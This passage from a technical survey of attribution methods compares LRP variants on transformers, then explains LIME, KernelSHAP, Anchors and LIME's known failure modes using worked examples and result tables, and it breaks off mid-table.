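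You et al. also compared the two methods on BERT, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned for sentiment classification. They computed leave-one-out scores by hiding one token at a time from the attention layers. They also calculated the gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first deletion curves; a larger gap is better.

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
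|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlates much better with the leave-one-out scores, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger deletion gap. On IMDB, CP-LRP does better on both measures, though its correlation is only 0.01 higher. You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on deletion and insertion, but their IMDB results contradict this.

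The top row helps explain why the two tests can disagree. Leave-one-out scores themselves do worse on the deletion test than either LRP method, and on IMDB their gap is less than half as large. They measure the effect of removing one token alone. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive prediction, both words get a score of zero. The deletion test removes tokens cumulatively, so a method does better on it if it ranks both words highly. Long reviews are more likely to contain such repetition.

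Another difference is that the correlation depends on the sizes of the scores, whereas the deletion curves depend only on their order. The two research groups also removed tokens differently. You and colleagues hid a token from attention, which redistributes its attention weight among the others. Achtibat and colleagues set the token's vector to zero but left its position in the sequence, where it can still receive attention. The leave-one-out comparison is more useful for learning what would happen without one particular word, and the deletion test is more useful for finding a set of words that together support the prediction.

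You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement with the leave-one-out scores to its softmax rule. The rule uses the softmax's slope at the current attention scores, but removing a token is a large change whose effect the slope may predict badly. To find where this matters most, they switched some of BERT's layers from AttnLRP to CP-LRP. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results fit this less well, since switching the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but switching only the last two lowered it to 0.20.

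### A test based on grammar

Arras and colleagues evaluated explanation methods without removing tokens. They used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a language model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and explained the difference between the two verbs' logits. Since the verb must agree with its subject, a good explanation should rank the subject highly. They scored each method by the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a subject token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

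The comparison included ALTI-Logit, another decomposition method. It adds up what each layer contributes to the final token vector and traces the attention layers' contributions back to the input tokens. Like CP-LRP, it treats the attention weights as constants, but it does not trace the feed-forward layers' contributions any further back.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient size | Gradient × input | Random |
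|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.551 | 0.249 | 0.149 |
| GPT2-small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

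The best method depends on the model family. AttnLRP leads clearly on the Llama models but comes third on both GPT-2 models, and on BERT-base the size of the gradient does slightly better. Arras and colleagues, who include two of AttnLRP's developers, could not explain the difference. Their test assumes that a model that chose the right verb relied on the subject, although it might have relied on another word with the same grammatical number. Even so, the results suggest that a method that works well on one transformer may not be the best choice for another.

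### Relevance inside the network

LRP assigns relevance to every neuron in its backward pass, so researchers also use it to study a transformer's components. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to score attention heads, stopping the backward pass at the layer of interest. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) improved the relevance scores of the inputs by separating the relevance of important heads from that of the other heads.

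Achtibat and colleagues applied AttnLRP to single neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model. For a prompt about where the ice bear lives, the model output "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons, in layer 17, was also strongly active on sentences about cold weather. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model generated text placing ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the two neurons together affect the output, but not that AttnLRP ranks neurons better than other methods, because strongly amplifying a sweets neuron might have produced a similar answer anyway.

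A more systematic way to test components is to replace an activation with its value from a different prompt and see how the output changes. This takes a lot of computation in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effect from gradients. Arras and colleagues suggested that decomposition methods might give better estimates. Relevance patching (RelP) does this by replacing the gradients with LRP's propagation factors. It is used to find circuits, which are groups of components that together produce a behaviour. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) is a later method for attributing outputs to components.

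### Token positions and new architectures

Attention on its own takes no account of word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some add a position vector P to the token's own vector E at the input. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier methods left the position's share of the relevance out of the explanation. They recover it with the usual ε rule for a sum:

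R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R(P + E)

If one entry of the combined vector is the sum of 3 from the token and 1 from its position, and its relevance is 8, the token receives 6 and the position 2. Many recent language models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. For these models, Bakish and colleagues collect relevance for the rotations in every layer, then add the positive parts to the token's score.

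On LLaMa 2 with IMDB reviews, this raised the score for adding the most relevant tokens first from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796. On a larger Llama 3 model, the score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions but only from 0.559 to 0.562 for predicting the next word. Results for image classifiers were mixed. Removing the least relevant patches first did less damage than with AttnLRP, which is the better outcome, but AttnLRP was better at finding the most relevant patches in half of the comparisons.

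Much of the improvement depends on how the method combines the layers. Without separate, positive-only totals for each layer, the LLaMa 2 result fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Because the method discards negative scores, the scores in the final map also no longer add up to the output, even though Bakish and colleagues present conservation as a main reason for tracing positions.

A more practical obstacle is that LRP software usually needs new code for each architecture. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, try to remove this obstacle with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to elementary operations such as additions and matrix multiplications. Deep learning software already records these operations to compute gradients, but it does not store every value LRP needs. For instance, the gradient of a + b does not depend on a or b, so the software discards both numbers. DynamicLRP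 postpones such a step, continues backwards until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones, and completes the step.

One relevance propagation method, with rules for 47 operations, covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations recorded in 15 architectures, including the speech recogniser Whisper and Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. On the image classifier VGG, the area between its deletion curves was 1.77, compared with 1.69 for a specialised implementation. On SQuAD v2, the token with the highest relevance score fell within the answer 93.70% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large.

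Coverage means only that an operation has a rule, and one of these rules is questionable. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two terms. With terms of 5 and −2, this splits a relevance of 3 into 2.14 and 0.86, the misleading result in Bach and colleagues' counterexample. Working one operation at a time can also make the scores depend on how a programmer wrote the calculation, as in the x1·x2·x3 example.

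## Fitting a local linear surrogate: LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME needs no propagation rules because it uses only the network's outputs on altered versions of one input. But the user must choose how to alter the input and which altered versions count as close to the original, and both choices affect the scores.

### The algorithm

Networks often receive inputs that people cannot easily read, such as a long vector of numbers for each word. LIME therefore also describes the input by its readable parts, in an *interpretable representation*. Ribeiro and colleagues use words as the parts of a text, and patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels, as the parts of an image. A mask lists a 1 for each part that is present and a 0 for each part that is switched off, so the mask of the original input contains only ones.

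To explain one prediction, LIME takes these steps:

1. Divide the input x into readable parts.
2. Create N random masks. For each mask, first draw how many parts to keep, then draw which ones.
3. Turn each mask z′ back into an ordinary input z and run the network to get f(z).
4. Give each sample a weight that depends on how close z is to x.
5. Select at most K parts and fit a weighted linear regression that predicts f(z) from the mask.
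6. Report the coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the part tends to raise the output among the sampled inputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as a minimisation over a family G of simple models:

explanation = the model g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The family could contain decision trees or lists of rules, but their experiments use linear models. The first term is the weighted squared error between the surrogate and the network:

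L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The function π is the *locality kernel*. It equals 1 for the original input and falls towards 0 as the distance D grows, at a rate controlled by the bandwidth σ. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images.

The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. In the standard version it is infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients, which limits the explanation to at most K parts. Finding the best K parts would take too long, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 super-pixels out of 100. LIME instead uses an approximation based on the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. It gradually relaxes the Lasso penalty until K parts have entered the model, then drops the penalty and refits their coefficients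 by least squares.

Each run explains one class, and its running time depends mainly on the model being explained. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest on a laptop in under three seconds. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image classifier, took about ten minutes.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. In one explanation, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" still helped predict the label because it appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

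### What it means to switch a part off

Like leave-one-out scores, LIME needs something to put in place of a missing part. The replacement depends on the type of data.

| Input | Readable part | Replacement when the part is off |
|---|---|---|
| Text | a word | nothing, or a placeholder such as "UNK" |
| Image | a super-pixel | grey, or the average colour of the area |
| Table | a category, or a range of a numerical column | another category, or a value from another range |

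Tables take the most work to divide into readable parts. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes how LIME divides each numerical column into ranges, or bins. Suppose a column has the bins "below 2", "2 to 7" and "above 7", and the row to be explained has the value 4. The readable part is then "between 2 and 7", and its coefficient compares rows inside this range with rows outside it. The coefficient doesn't measure the effect of a change from 4 to 5, because both values are in the same bin.

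To run the network on a sampled row, LIME also has to convert each bin back into a number. It draws that number from a normal distribution fitted to the training values in the bin and truncated at the bin's edges. Two runs with identical masks can therefore send different rows to the network. Sokol and colleagues identify this step as a source of the randomness that earlier critics of LIME had noticed without finding where it came from.

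The representation also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent super-pixels can explain the label.

### A surrogate for the small network

The two-input network from the earlier sections has only four masks, so random sampling is unnecessary. The input is (2, 1), and "off" means zero. The table gives the network's output for each mask, followed by the outputs of two linear surrogates. The first surrogate weights the four rows equally, and the second weights them 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, in the order shown.

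| x1 | x2 | Network | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3 | 3.5 | 3.13 |
| on | off | 6 | 5.5 | 5.73 |
| off | on | −1 | −1.5 | −1.27 |
| off | off | 0 | 0.5 | 1.33 |

With equal weights, the coefficients are 5 for x1 and −2 for x2, and the intercept is 0.5. With unequal weights, the coefficients are 4.4 and −2.6, and the intercept is 1.33. Neither surrogate reproduces the output being explained, which is 3, but the second comes closer because it gives that row more weight.

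The mismatch arises because the inputs interact. On its own, x1 raises the output from 0 to 6, and x2 lowers it from 0 to −1. If these effects added up, the output with both inputs on would be 5. It is actually 3, so the combination contributes a further −2, and a linear surrogate has no term for this interaction. With equal weights, the fit adds half of it to each input's coefficient, which gives 6 − 1 = 5 for x1 and −1 − 1 = −2 for x2.

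A narrower kernel assigns more of the interaction to both inputs at once. With Euclidean distance on the masks, D² is the number of parts that are off, and the exponential kernel gives these results:

| Bandwidth σ | Weight, one part off | Weight, both off | x1 | x2 | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 4.88 | −2.12 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 4.54 | −2.46 | 1.07 |
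| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 4.04 | −2.96 | 1.93 |
| close to 0 | – | – | 4 | −3 | 2 |

In the limit, the coefficients equal the leave-one-out scores of 4 and −3. The mask with both parts off has almost no influence, so the surrogate fits only the original input and the two inputs with one part missing. Both coefficients include the full interaction of −2, and the intercept of 2 corrects for counting it twice.

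LIME's explanation approaches a different limit when it samples continuous values, as it can for tables without bins. The samples can then be arbitrarily close to the original, so a very narrow kernel recovers the derivatives, which are 3 and −3 here.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's kernel is a practical choice with no theory behind it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked which weights would give a linear surrogate certain desirable properties. Their answer uses the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players.

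As mentioned in connection with DeepLIFT, the Shapley value of a part is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the parts could switch on. For M parts, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of parts that does not contain i. The number of parts in S is |S|, and v(S) is the output when only those parts are on. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly those in S come before i.

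The small network's two inputs can be added in two orders. If x1 is added first, it changes the output by 6 and x2 then changes it by −3. If x2 is added first, it changes the output by −1 and x1 then changes it by 4. The averages are (6 + 4)/2 = 5 for x1 and (−3 − 1)/2 = −2 for x2, which add up to the output of 3.

Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that consist of an intercept plus one score for each part that is present. They prove that only Shapley values meet three requirements:

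- **Local accuracy:** the intercept and the scores add up to the output for the explained input.
- **Missingness:** a part that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the network changes so that a part's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, its score does not fall.

Local accuracy resembles conservation, but the scores add up to the difference between the output and its value with everything off, not to the whole output. Leave-one-out scores fail this requirement in the small network because they add up to 4 − 3 = 1, while the output differs from its all-off value by 3.

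The Shapley values also solve a regression like LIME's. An earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), had already described LIME's examples as approximations of such values with a different kernel. Lundberg and Lee derived the kernel that makes the match exact. They drop the complexity penalty and give a mask with k parts on the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / (C(M, k) · k · (M − k))

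where C(M, k) is the number of masks with k parts on. When k is 0 or M, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The surrogate must then match the network exactly on the empty mask and the full one. In practice, these two conditions become constraints on the regression. The method is called KernelSHAP, where SHAP stands for "Shapley additive explanations".

In the small network, the constraints set the intercept to 0 and require φ1 + φ2 = 3. Both remaining masks have a weight of 1/2, so the regression minimises

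½ · (6 − φ1)² + ½ · (−1 − φ2)²

Replacing φ2 with 3 − φ1 gives φ1 = 5 and φ2 = −2, as before.

Equal weights produced the same coefficients, but the two weightings generally give different ones when there are more than two parts. The product x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4) is 24 with all parts on and 0 for the other seven masks. An equally weighted regression gives each input a coefficient of 6, with an intercept of −6, so it predicts 12 when all parts are on, where the true output is 24. KernelSHAP gives each input a coefficient of 8, with an intercept of 0.

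The Shapley kernel also has a different shape from LIME's. It gives equally high weights to masks with almost everything on and masks with almost everything off. With 15 parts, a mask with one part on has the same weight as a mask with 14 on, and 1,716 times the weight of a mask with seven on. KernelSHAP is therefore local only in that it builds all its samples from one input.

An exact calculation requires running the network on every mask, which takes 32,768 runs for 15 parts and more than a billion for 30, so KernelSHAP usually works from a sample of masks. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one using all of its 10 features and one using 3 out of 100, with 200 repetitions at each sample size. KernelSHAP estimated the Shapley values more accurately than an older sampling method did with the same number of runs. LIME's scores sometimes settled at values quite different from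 the Shapley values, which is an error only if one accepts the Shapley value as the goal.

Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with human judgement. In one task, 30 people read about a sickness score that was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, each leave-one-out score is −3 because removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. Each Shapley value is 1. In another, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men, where the best individual result had determined the profit. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. But the tasks asked people to assign credit, and Shapley values were invented for dividing credit, so the result is weaker evidence that they are the best way to find out how a network behaves.

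The proof of uniqueness also assumes that the user has chosen a definition of "off". Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the values of the parts that are on. Sarpong and Commey explain that this *conditional* version generally differs from the *marginal* version, which fills in the missing parts without regard to the known ones. The two agree only when the features are independent.

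Suppose a network computes f(x) = x1 and ignores x2, but in the data both features are always equal and take the values 0 and 2 equally often. At the input (2, 2), the output is 1 above its average. The conditional version gives each feature a score of 0.5, because knowing x2 reveals x1. The marginal version gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. KernelSHAP usually assumes independence to save computation, so it returns the marginal scores. Marginal scores describe the network's calculation better, but computing them requires running the network on inputs such as (0, 2), which never occur in the data.

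### Replacing the sampler, the representation or the surrogate

LIME is one combination of three modules that a user can change separately: the interpretable representation, the sampler and the surrogate model. Sokol and colleagues divide surrogate methods this way in their framework bLIMEy, short for "build LIME yourself".

The modules constrain one another. For a table, sampling rows first and sorting them into bins afterwards removes the extra randomness described above, because LIME never has to convert a bin back into a number. But the bins had also kept the explanation focused on the chosen row, so the new sampler now has to do this by staying close to that row. It also has to reach inputs that the network treats differently, because a surrogate has no variation to fit if every sampled row gets the same output.

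Using a decision tree instead of a linear model lets the surrogate represent interactions. A tree that splits on x1 and then on x2 reproduces all four outputs of the small network exactly. However, trees can become large, and one that separates every mask of 10 parts needs 1,024 leaves. Sokol and colleagues compared a linear surrogate with a tree on two interlocking crescents of points, a standard test with a curved boundary. The linear surrogate put part of one crescent on the wrong side, while the tree followed the boundary closely and gave readable conditions such as "the first feature is at most 0.265". They chose the explained point to show this contrast, so the example does not show how often a tree would help.

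*LIMEtree* (2020) fits a single tree to the probabilities of several classes, so its explanations for "cat" and "dog" use the same conditions. Separate surrogates may split on different features, which makes their explanations hard to compare.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compared three surrogates on eight tabular datasets. Their new surrogate is a decision tree rewritten as a small neural network. Each yes-or-no split becomes a smooth transition, and gradient descent then adjusts the splits. The table shows surrogate fidelity for five of the datasets, measured as R². An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the explained network perfectly on the sampled inputs, and 0 means it does no better than a constant.

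| Dataset | Linear | Tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight datasets, and the linear model had the highest on Ames Housing. The ordinary tree did worse than the linear model on Diabetes and Ames Housing, so a more flexible surrogate is not always more faithful.

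The neural tree was less stable on some datasets. On Digits, the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs was 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the linear model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation can help a user find a more faithful explanation, but the user would have to measure the fidelity of each run to choose one. They did not test whether people can understand the neural tree. With smooth splits, an input partly follows several branches, so the rule along one branch no longer describes the whole calculation.

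### Rules instead of coefficients

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the inventors of LIME, proposes a surrogate method that returns no scores. The method addresses the problem that a reader cannot tell where a linear explanation applies. For example, LIME may give "not" a positive weight in the sentence "This movie is not bad", and the reader may wrongly expect "not" to be positive elsewhere.

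An *anchor* is a condition that is enough to keep the prediction the same. In this example, it is the presence of both "not" and "bad". Two quantities describe a rule A:

precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that A holds for the sample z

coverage(A) = probability that A holds for a sample z

The method looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach a required precision, 95% in the paper. For the small network, the prediction is whether the output is positive, and the four masks are sampled equally often. The rule "x1 is on" leaves outputs of 3 and 6, so its precision is 100% and its coverage is 50%. The rule "x2 is on" leaves 3 and −1, so its precision is only 50%. The anchor is therefore "x1 is on", which shows when the prediction holds but not that x2 lowers the output.

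Checking every possible rule would take too long. The basic search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest estimated precision. It uses a bandit algorithm to concentrate sampling on the most promising candidate rules. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting rules found for other inputs.

Anchors also differs from LIME in that it replaces missing words with similar ones of the same part of speech and covers missing super-pixels with another photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a system that answered questions about a photograph, and found that the single word "What" was an anchor for the answer "dog". The system gave that answer even to "What floor is featured in this picture?" A list of word weights for one question might not have shown this flaw. The rule's precision still holds only for the kinds of altered input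 that the method sampled.

### LIME variants and the cost of queries

Researchers have modified nearly every step of LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 50 variants and sorts them by the step they change and the problem they address. Some change how the input is split into readable parts. audioLIME splits a recording into sources such as vocals and drums, so that the user can listen to the explanation, and DSEG-LIME uses a large image-segmentation model to produce patches that correspond better to objects. Others change the sampler or the kernel. MeLIME generates samples that resemble the training data, and OptiLIME searches for a suitable kernel bandwidth.

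It is hard to tell which LIME variants are improvements. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of them, and many papers compared a new variant only with the original. Most variants aim to improve fidelity, stability or readability, and the review lists only three meant mainly to save time.

Explaining a prediction with 5,000 samples means running the network 5,000 times. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) point out in *Green LIME* that many of these runs are nearly useless. When tabular features are not binned, LIME draws samples from a wide normal distribution, and the kernel gives the distant ones almost no weight.

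The alternative uses methods from the statistical design of experiments. Before running the network, it calculates which sample points would determine the surrogate's coefficients most precisely for a given kernel. Points far from the input being explained are better for measuring a slope, but the kernel gives them less weight, so the best points lie at an intermediate distance. With one feature, there are two such points, one on each side of the input. The method places most samples close to these points, with small random shifts so that it does not run the network twice on the same input.

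Stadler and colleagues tested the design on a one-feature polynomial. They explained the output at 11 positions, using 10 samples per explanation and 100 repetitions. The new design had a lower average error than LIME at 10 of the 11 positions. The correlation between the surrogate and the model improved most, from 0.39 to 0.96, at the position with the narrowest kernel, where few of LIME's random samples would have fallen close enough to receive much weight.

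A single smooth feature is an easy case, and the test does not show how many queries the method would save on a table with dozens of columns. The test also relied on OptiLIME's method to choose a bandwidth for each position, which runs LIME repeatedly. A user who needed that search would use many of the queries the design was meant to save.

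## When a local surrogate misrepresents the network

Both linear surrogates of the small network failed to reproduce the output they were meant to explain because the network's inputs interact. LIME can also mislead when the model it explains is linear. In that case, we can calculate exactly what LIME returns.

### What LIME returns for a linear model

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) was the first published theoretical analysis of LIME for tabular data. They assumed a linear model, normally distributed samples and a regression with no penalty on large coefficients. With enough samples, each coefficient is close to the model's slope for that feature, multiplied by a factor that depends on the bins, the bandwidth and the value being explained. A feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero, so its coefficient is also zero apart from sampling noise.

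Garreau and von Luxburg describe LIME's coefficients as proportional to the gradient, but the factor differs between features, so the coefficients may not rank the features correctly. In one of their examples, the model is f(x) = 10·x1 − 10·x2 and ignores eight other features. At a bandwidth of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 disappeared but the coefficient of x1 remained.

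In a second paper, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the standard software, which measures distance by counting how many features have left their original bin. For a linear model, their result is

coefficient = slope · (average value in the explained bin − average value in the other bins)

where the averages refer to LIME's samples. The bandwidth drops out, but the bins still matter. Suppose the model is f(x) = x and the training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10:

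| Number of bins | Explained value | Average in its bin | Average in the other bins | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 |
| 4 | −1 | −2.5 | 0.83 | −3.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slope is 1 in every row. The negative coefficient in the second row is correct as a comparison, because values between −5 and 0 give lower outputs on average than the other values. But a reader could easily conclude that raising x would lower the output. In the third row, the only feature the model uses disappears from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg observed the same effect in an experiment with ten features, where switching from four bins to five brought all the coefficients close to zero.

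The surrogate can also be wrong at the explained point. With four bins, it predicts 2.5 for both x = 1 and x = 4, although the model returns 1 at x = 1. Apart from sampling noise, rows in the same bins get the same explanation, but two nearly identical rows on either side of a bin boundary can get very different ones. The first paper proves that the surrogate's error at the explained point generally stays above zero even for a linear model, so more samples do not help. Narrower bins reduce the error but make the explanations harder to read.

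### Why a very small bandwidth fails

Narrowing the kernel can make a linear surrogate less accurate, even though a smooth function looks almost linear at close range. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports this for a random forest trained on wine data. At a bandwidth of 0.1, all of LIME's coefficients were zero because nearly all the weight fell on the explained input itself, and a single point cannot determine a slope.

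In the small network, by contrast, the coefficients approached the leave-one-out scores of 4 and −3 as the bandwidth shrank. That calculation included every mask and used ordinary least squares. LIME's software uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty has little effect when many samples have substantial weight, but it largely determines the coefficients when almost none do.

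A single on/off part is enough to show this. Suppose that switching it off lowers the output by 4, and that LIME draws 5,000 samples, half of them with the part on. With the software's default penalty of 1 and the kernel from the previous section, the coefficient is

4 · S / (S + 1), where S = 2,500 · w / (1 + w) and w = exp(−1/σ²)

| Bandwidth σ | Weight w of a sample with the part off | Coefficient |
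|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 3.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.000015 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00 |

In their second paper, Garreau and von Luxburg say their formula implies that all coefficients tend to zero as the bandwidth shrinks. But the formula omits the penalty, and for linear models it does not contain the bandwidth at all. The coefficients vanish in their experiments because those experiments include the penalty.

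They also found that a coefficient can change sign as the bandwidth varies, so they recommend a wide kernel, which conflicts with the purpose of a local explanation. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) argues that LIME's default width is already too wide to count as local. Researchers disagree on what that default is. For a table with 13 columns, it would be 0.75 according to Gaudel and colleagues, 2.7 according to Shrestha and colleagues, and 3.1 according to Garreau and von Luxburg.

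Gaudel and colleagues propose a fix called s-LIME ("smoothed LIME"). LIME first draws its samples and then uses the bandwidth to weight them. In s-LIME, the bandwidth sets how far the samples lie from the input, and all samples have equal weight. To do this, s-LIME needs to change parts of the input only partially, so it darkens a super-pixel by a few per cent instead of blacking it out. For tables, it adds a little random noise to each number.

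As the bandwidth approaches zero, the s-LIME coefficients approach derivatives. For tabular data, these are the ordinary derivatives of the output, which are 3 and −3 for the small network at (2, 1). For an image with a black baseline, the limit is the derivative with respect to how much of each super-pixel is present, which equals gradient × input summed over the super-pixel. On the small network this gives 6 and −3. In this limit, s-LIME has the same faults as gradient × input, including a score of zero for a saturated input.

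Gaudel and colleagues measured surrogate fidelity as R² after choosing the best bandwidth for each method:

| Explained model and data | LIME | s-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 images | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 images | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| VGG-16, handwritten digits | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| ResNet, StarlightCurves time series | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Neural network, Compas table | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Random forest, Compas table | 0.30 | 0.30 |

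The s-LIME paper concludes that s-LIME is strictly more faithful than LIME except on models made of flat steps, such as decision trees and forests. The digits result is a small exception. On a forest, a very small bandwidth is useless because the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The method also does not work for text, because a word cannot be partly removed.

The R² values have a further weakness, because Gaudel and colleagues scored each method on its own samples. They avoided this problem in a second test, where they explained models whose important features they already knew and counted how many of those features each method found. For a logistic regression on the Compas data, s-LIME found all of them and LIME found 52%. For a decision tree on the same data, the two methods were almost equal, at 66% and 65%.

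### Why no neighbourhood suits every explanation

Changing the samples and weights in LIME's regression can turn it into other attribution methods, such as KernelSHAP. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) summarises further results of this kind, including that the same form covers the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat several attribution methods as local fits with different neighbourhoods and measures of error, and conclude that none is best on every neighbourhood.

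A linear surrogate can misrepresent a saturated function such as f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1 and the derivative is 0, so the surrogate with this slope is the constant 1. It is exact for every x above 1 but wrong by 1 at x = 0. A line through the outputs at x = 0 and x = 2 has a slope of 0.5 and is wrong by 0.5 at x = 1. No single line can show both that small changes around x = 2 have no effect, as the flat line does, and that removing the input changes the output, as the sloping line does.

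Before choosing a method, a user therefore has to decide which changes to the input matter. A loan applicant who wants to know the effect of earning slightly more can use samples close to their own record, but an auditor asking whether the model relies on income at all needs larger changes.

### Where researchers measure the error

Surrogate fidelity depends just as much on the inputs used to measure it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network on the two interlocking crescents described earlier. He picked 50 points where the network gave each class a probability of almost exactly one half. Around each point he drew 3,000 samples to fit a logistic regression and another 4,500 to test it. He measured the squared difference between the two models' probabilities on the test samples.

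Burger also reports a skill score, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's error to that of a constant prediction. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than the constant.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of test samples | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
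| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

The error near the explained points was twice the overall error, but it had little effect on the average because so few samples fell there. At the explained points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. The setting was difficult because the points lay on the decision boundary and the samples were widely spread. The surrogates also came from a plain logistic regression without LIME's kernel, so these results do not measure how often LIME fails. Still, a surrogate with a good average score can fit poorly at the one input a user asked about.

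Shrestha and colleagues propose a more accurate surrogate called high-fidelity LIME (HF-LIME). It draws samples directly from the region that the kernel weights most heavily, a technique from the earlier method LEMON. It then fits a sum of hinge functions such as max(0, x − 3), so its slope can change, unlike that of a straight line. They tested the surrogates on 50,000 new samples from the same region, using five datasets, three types of model and six bandwidths. HF-LIME's average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's.

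For neural networks at LIME's default bandwidth, the root-mean-square errors were:

| Dataset | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
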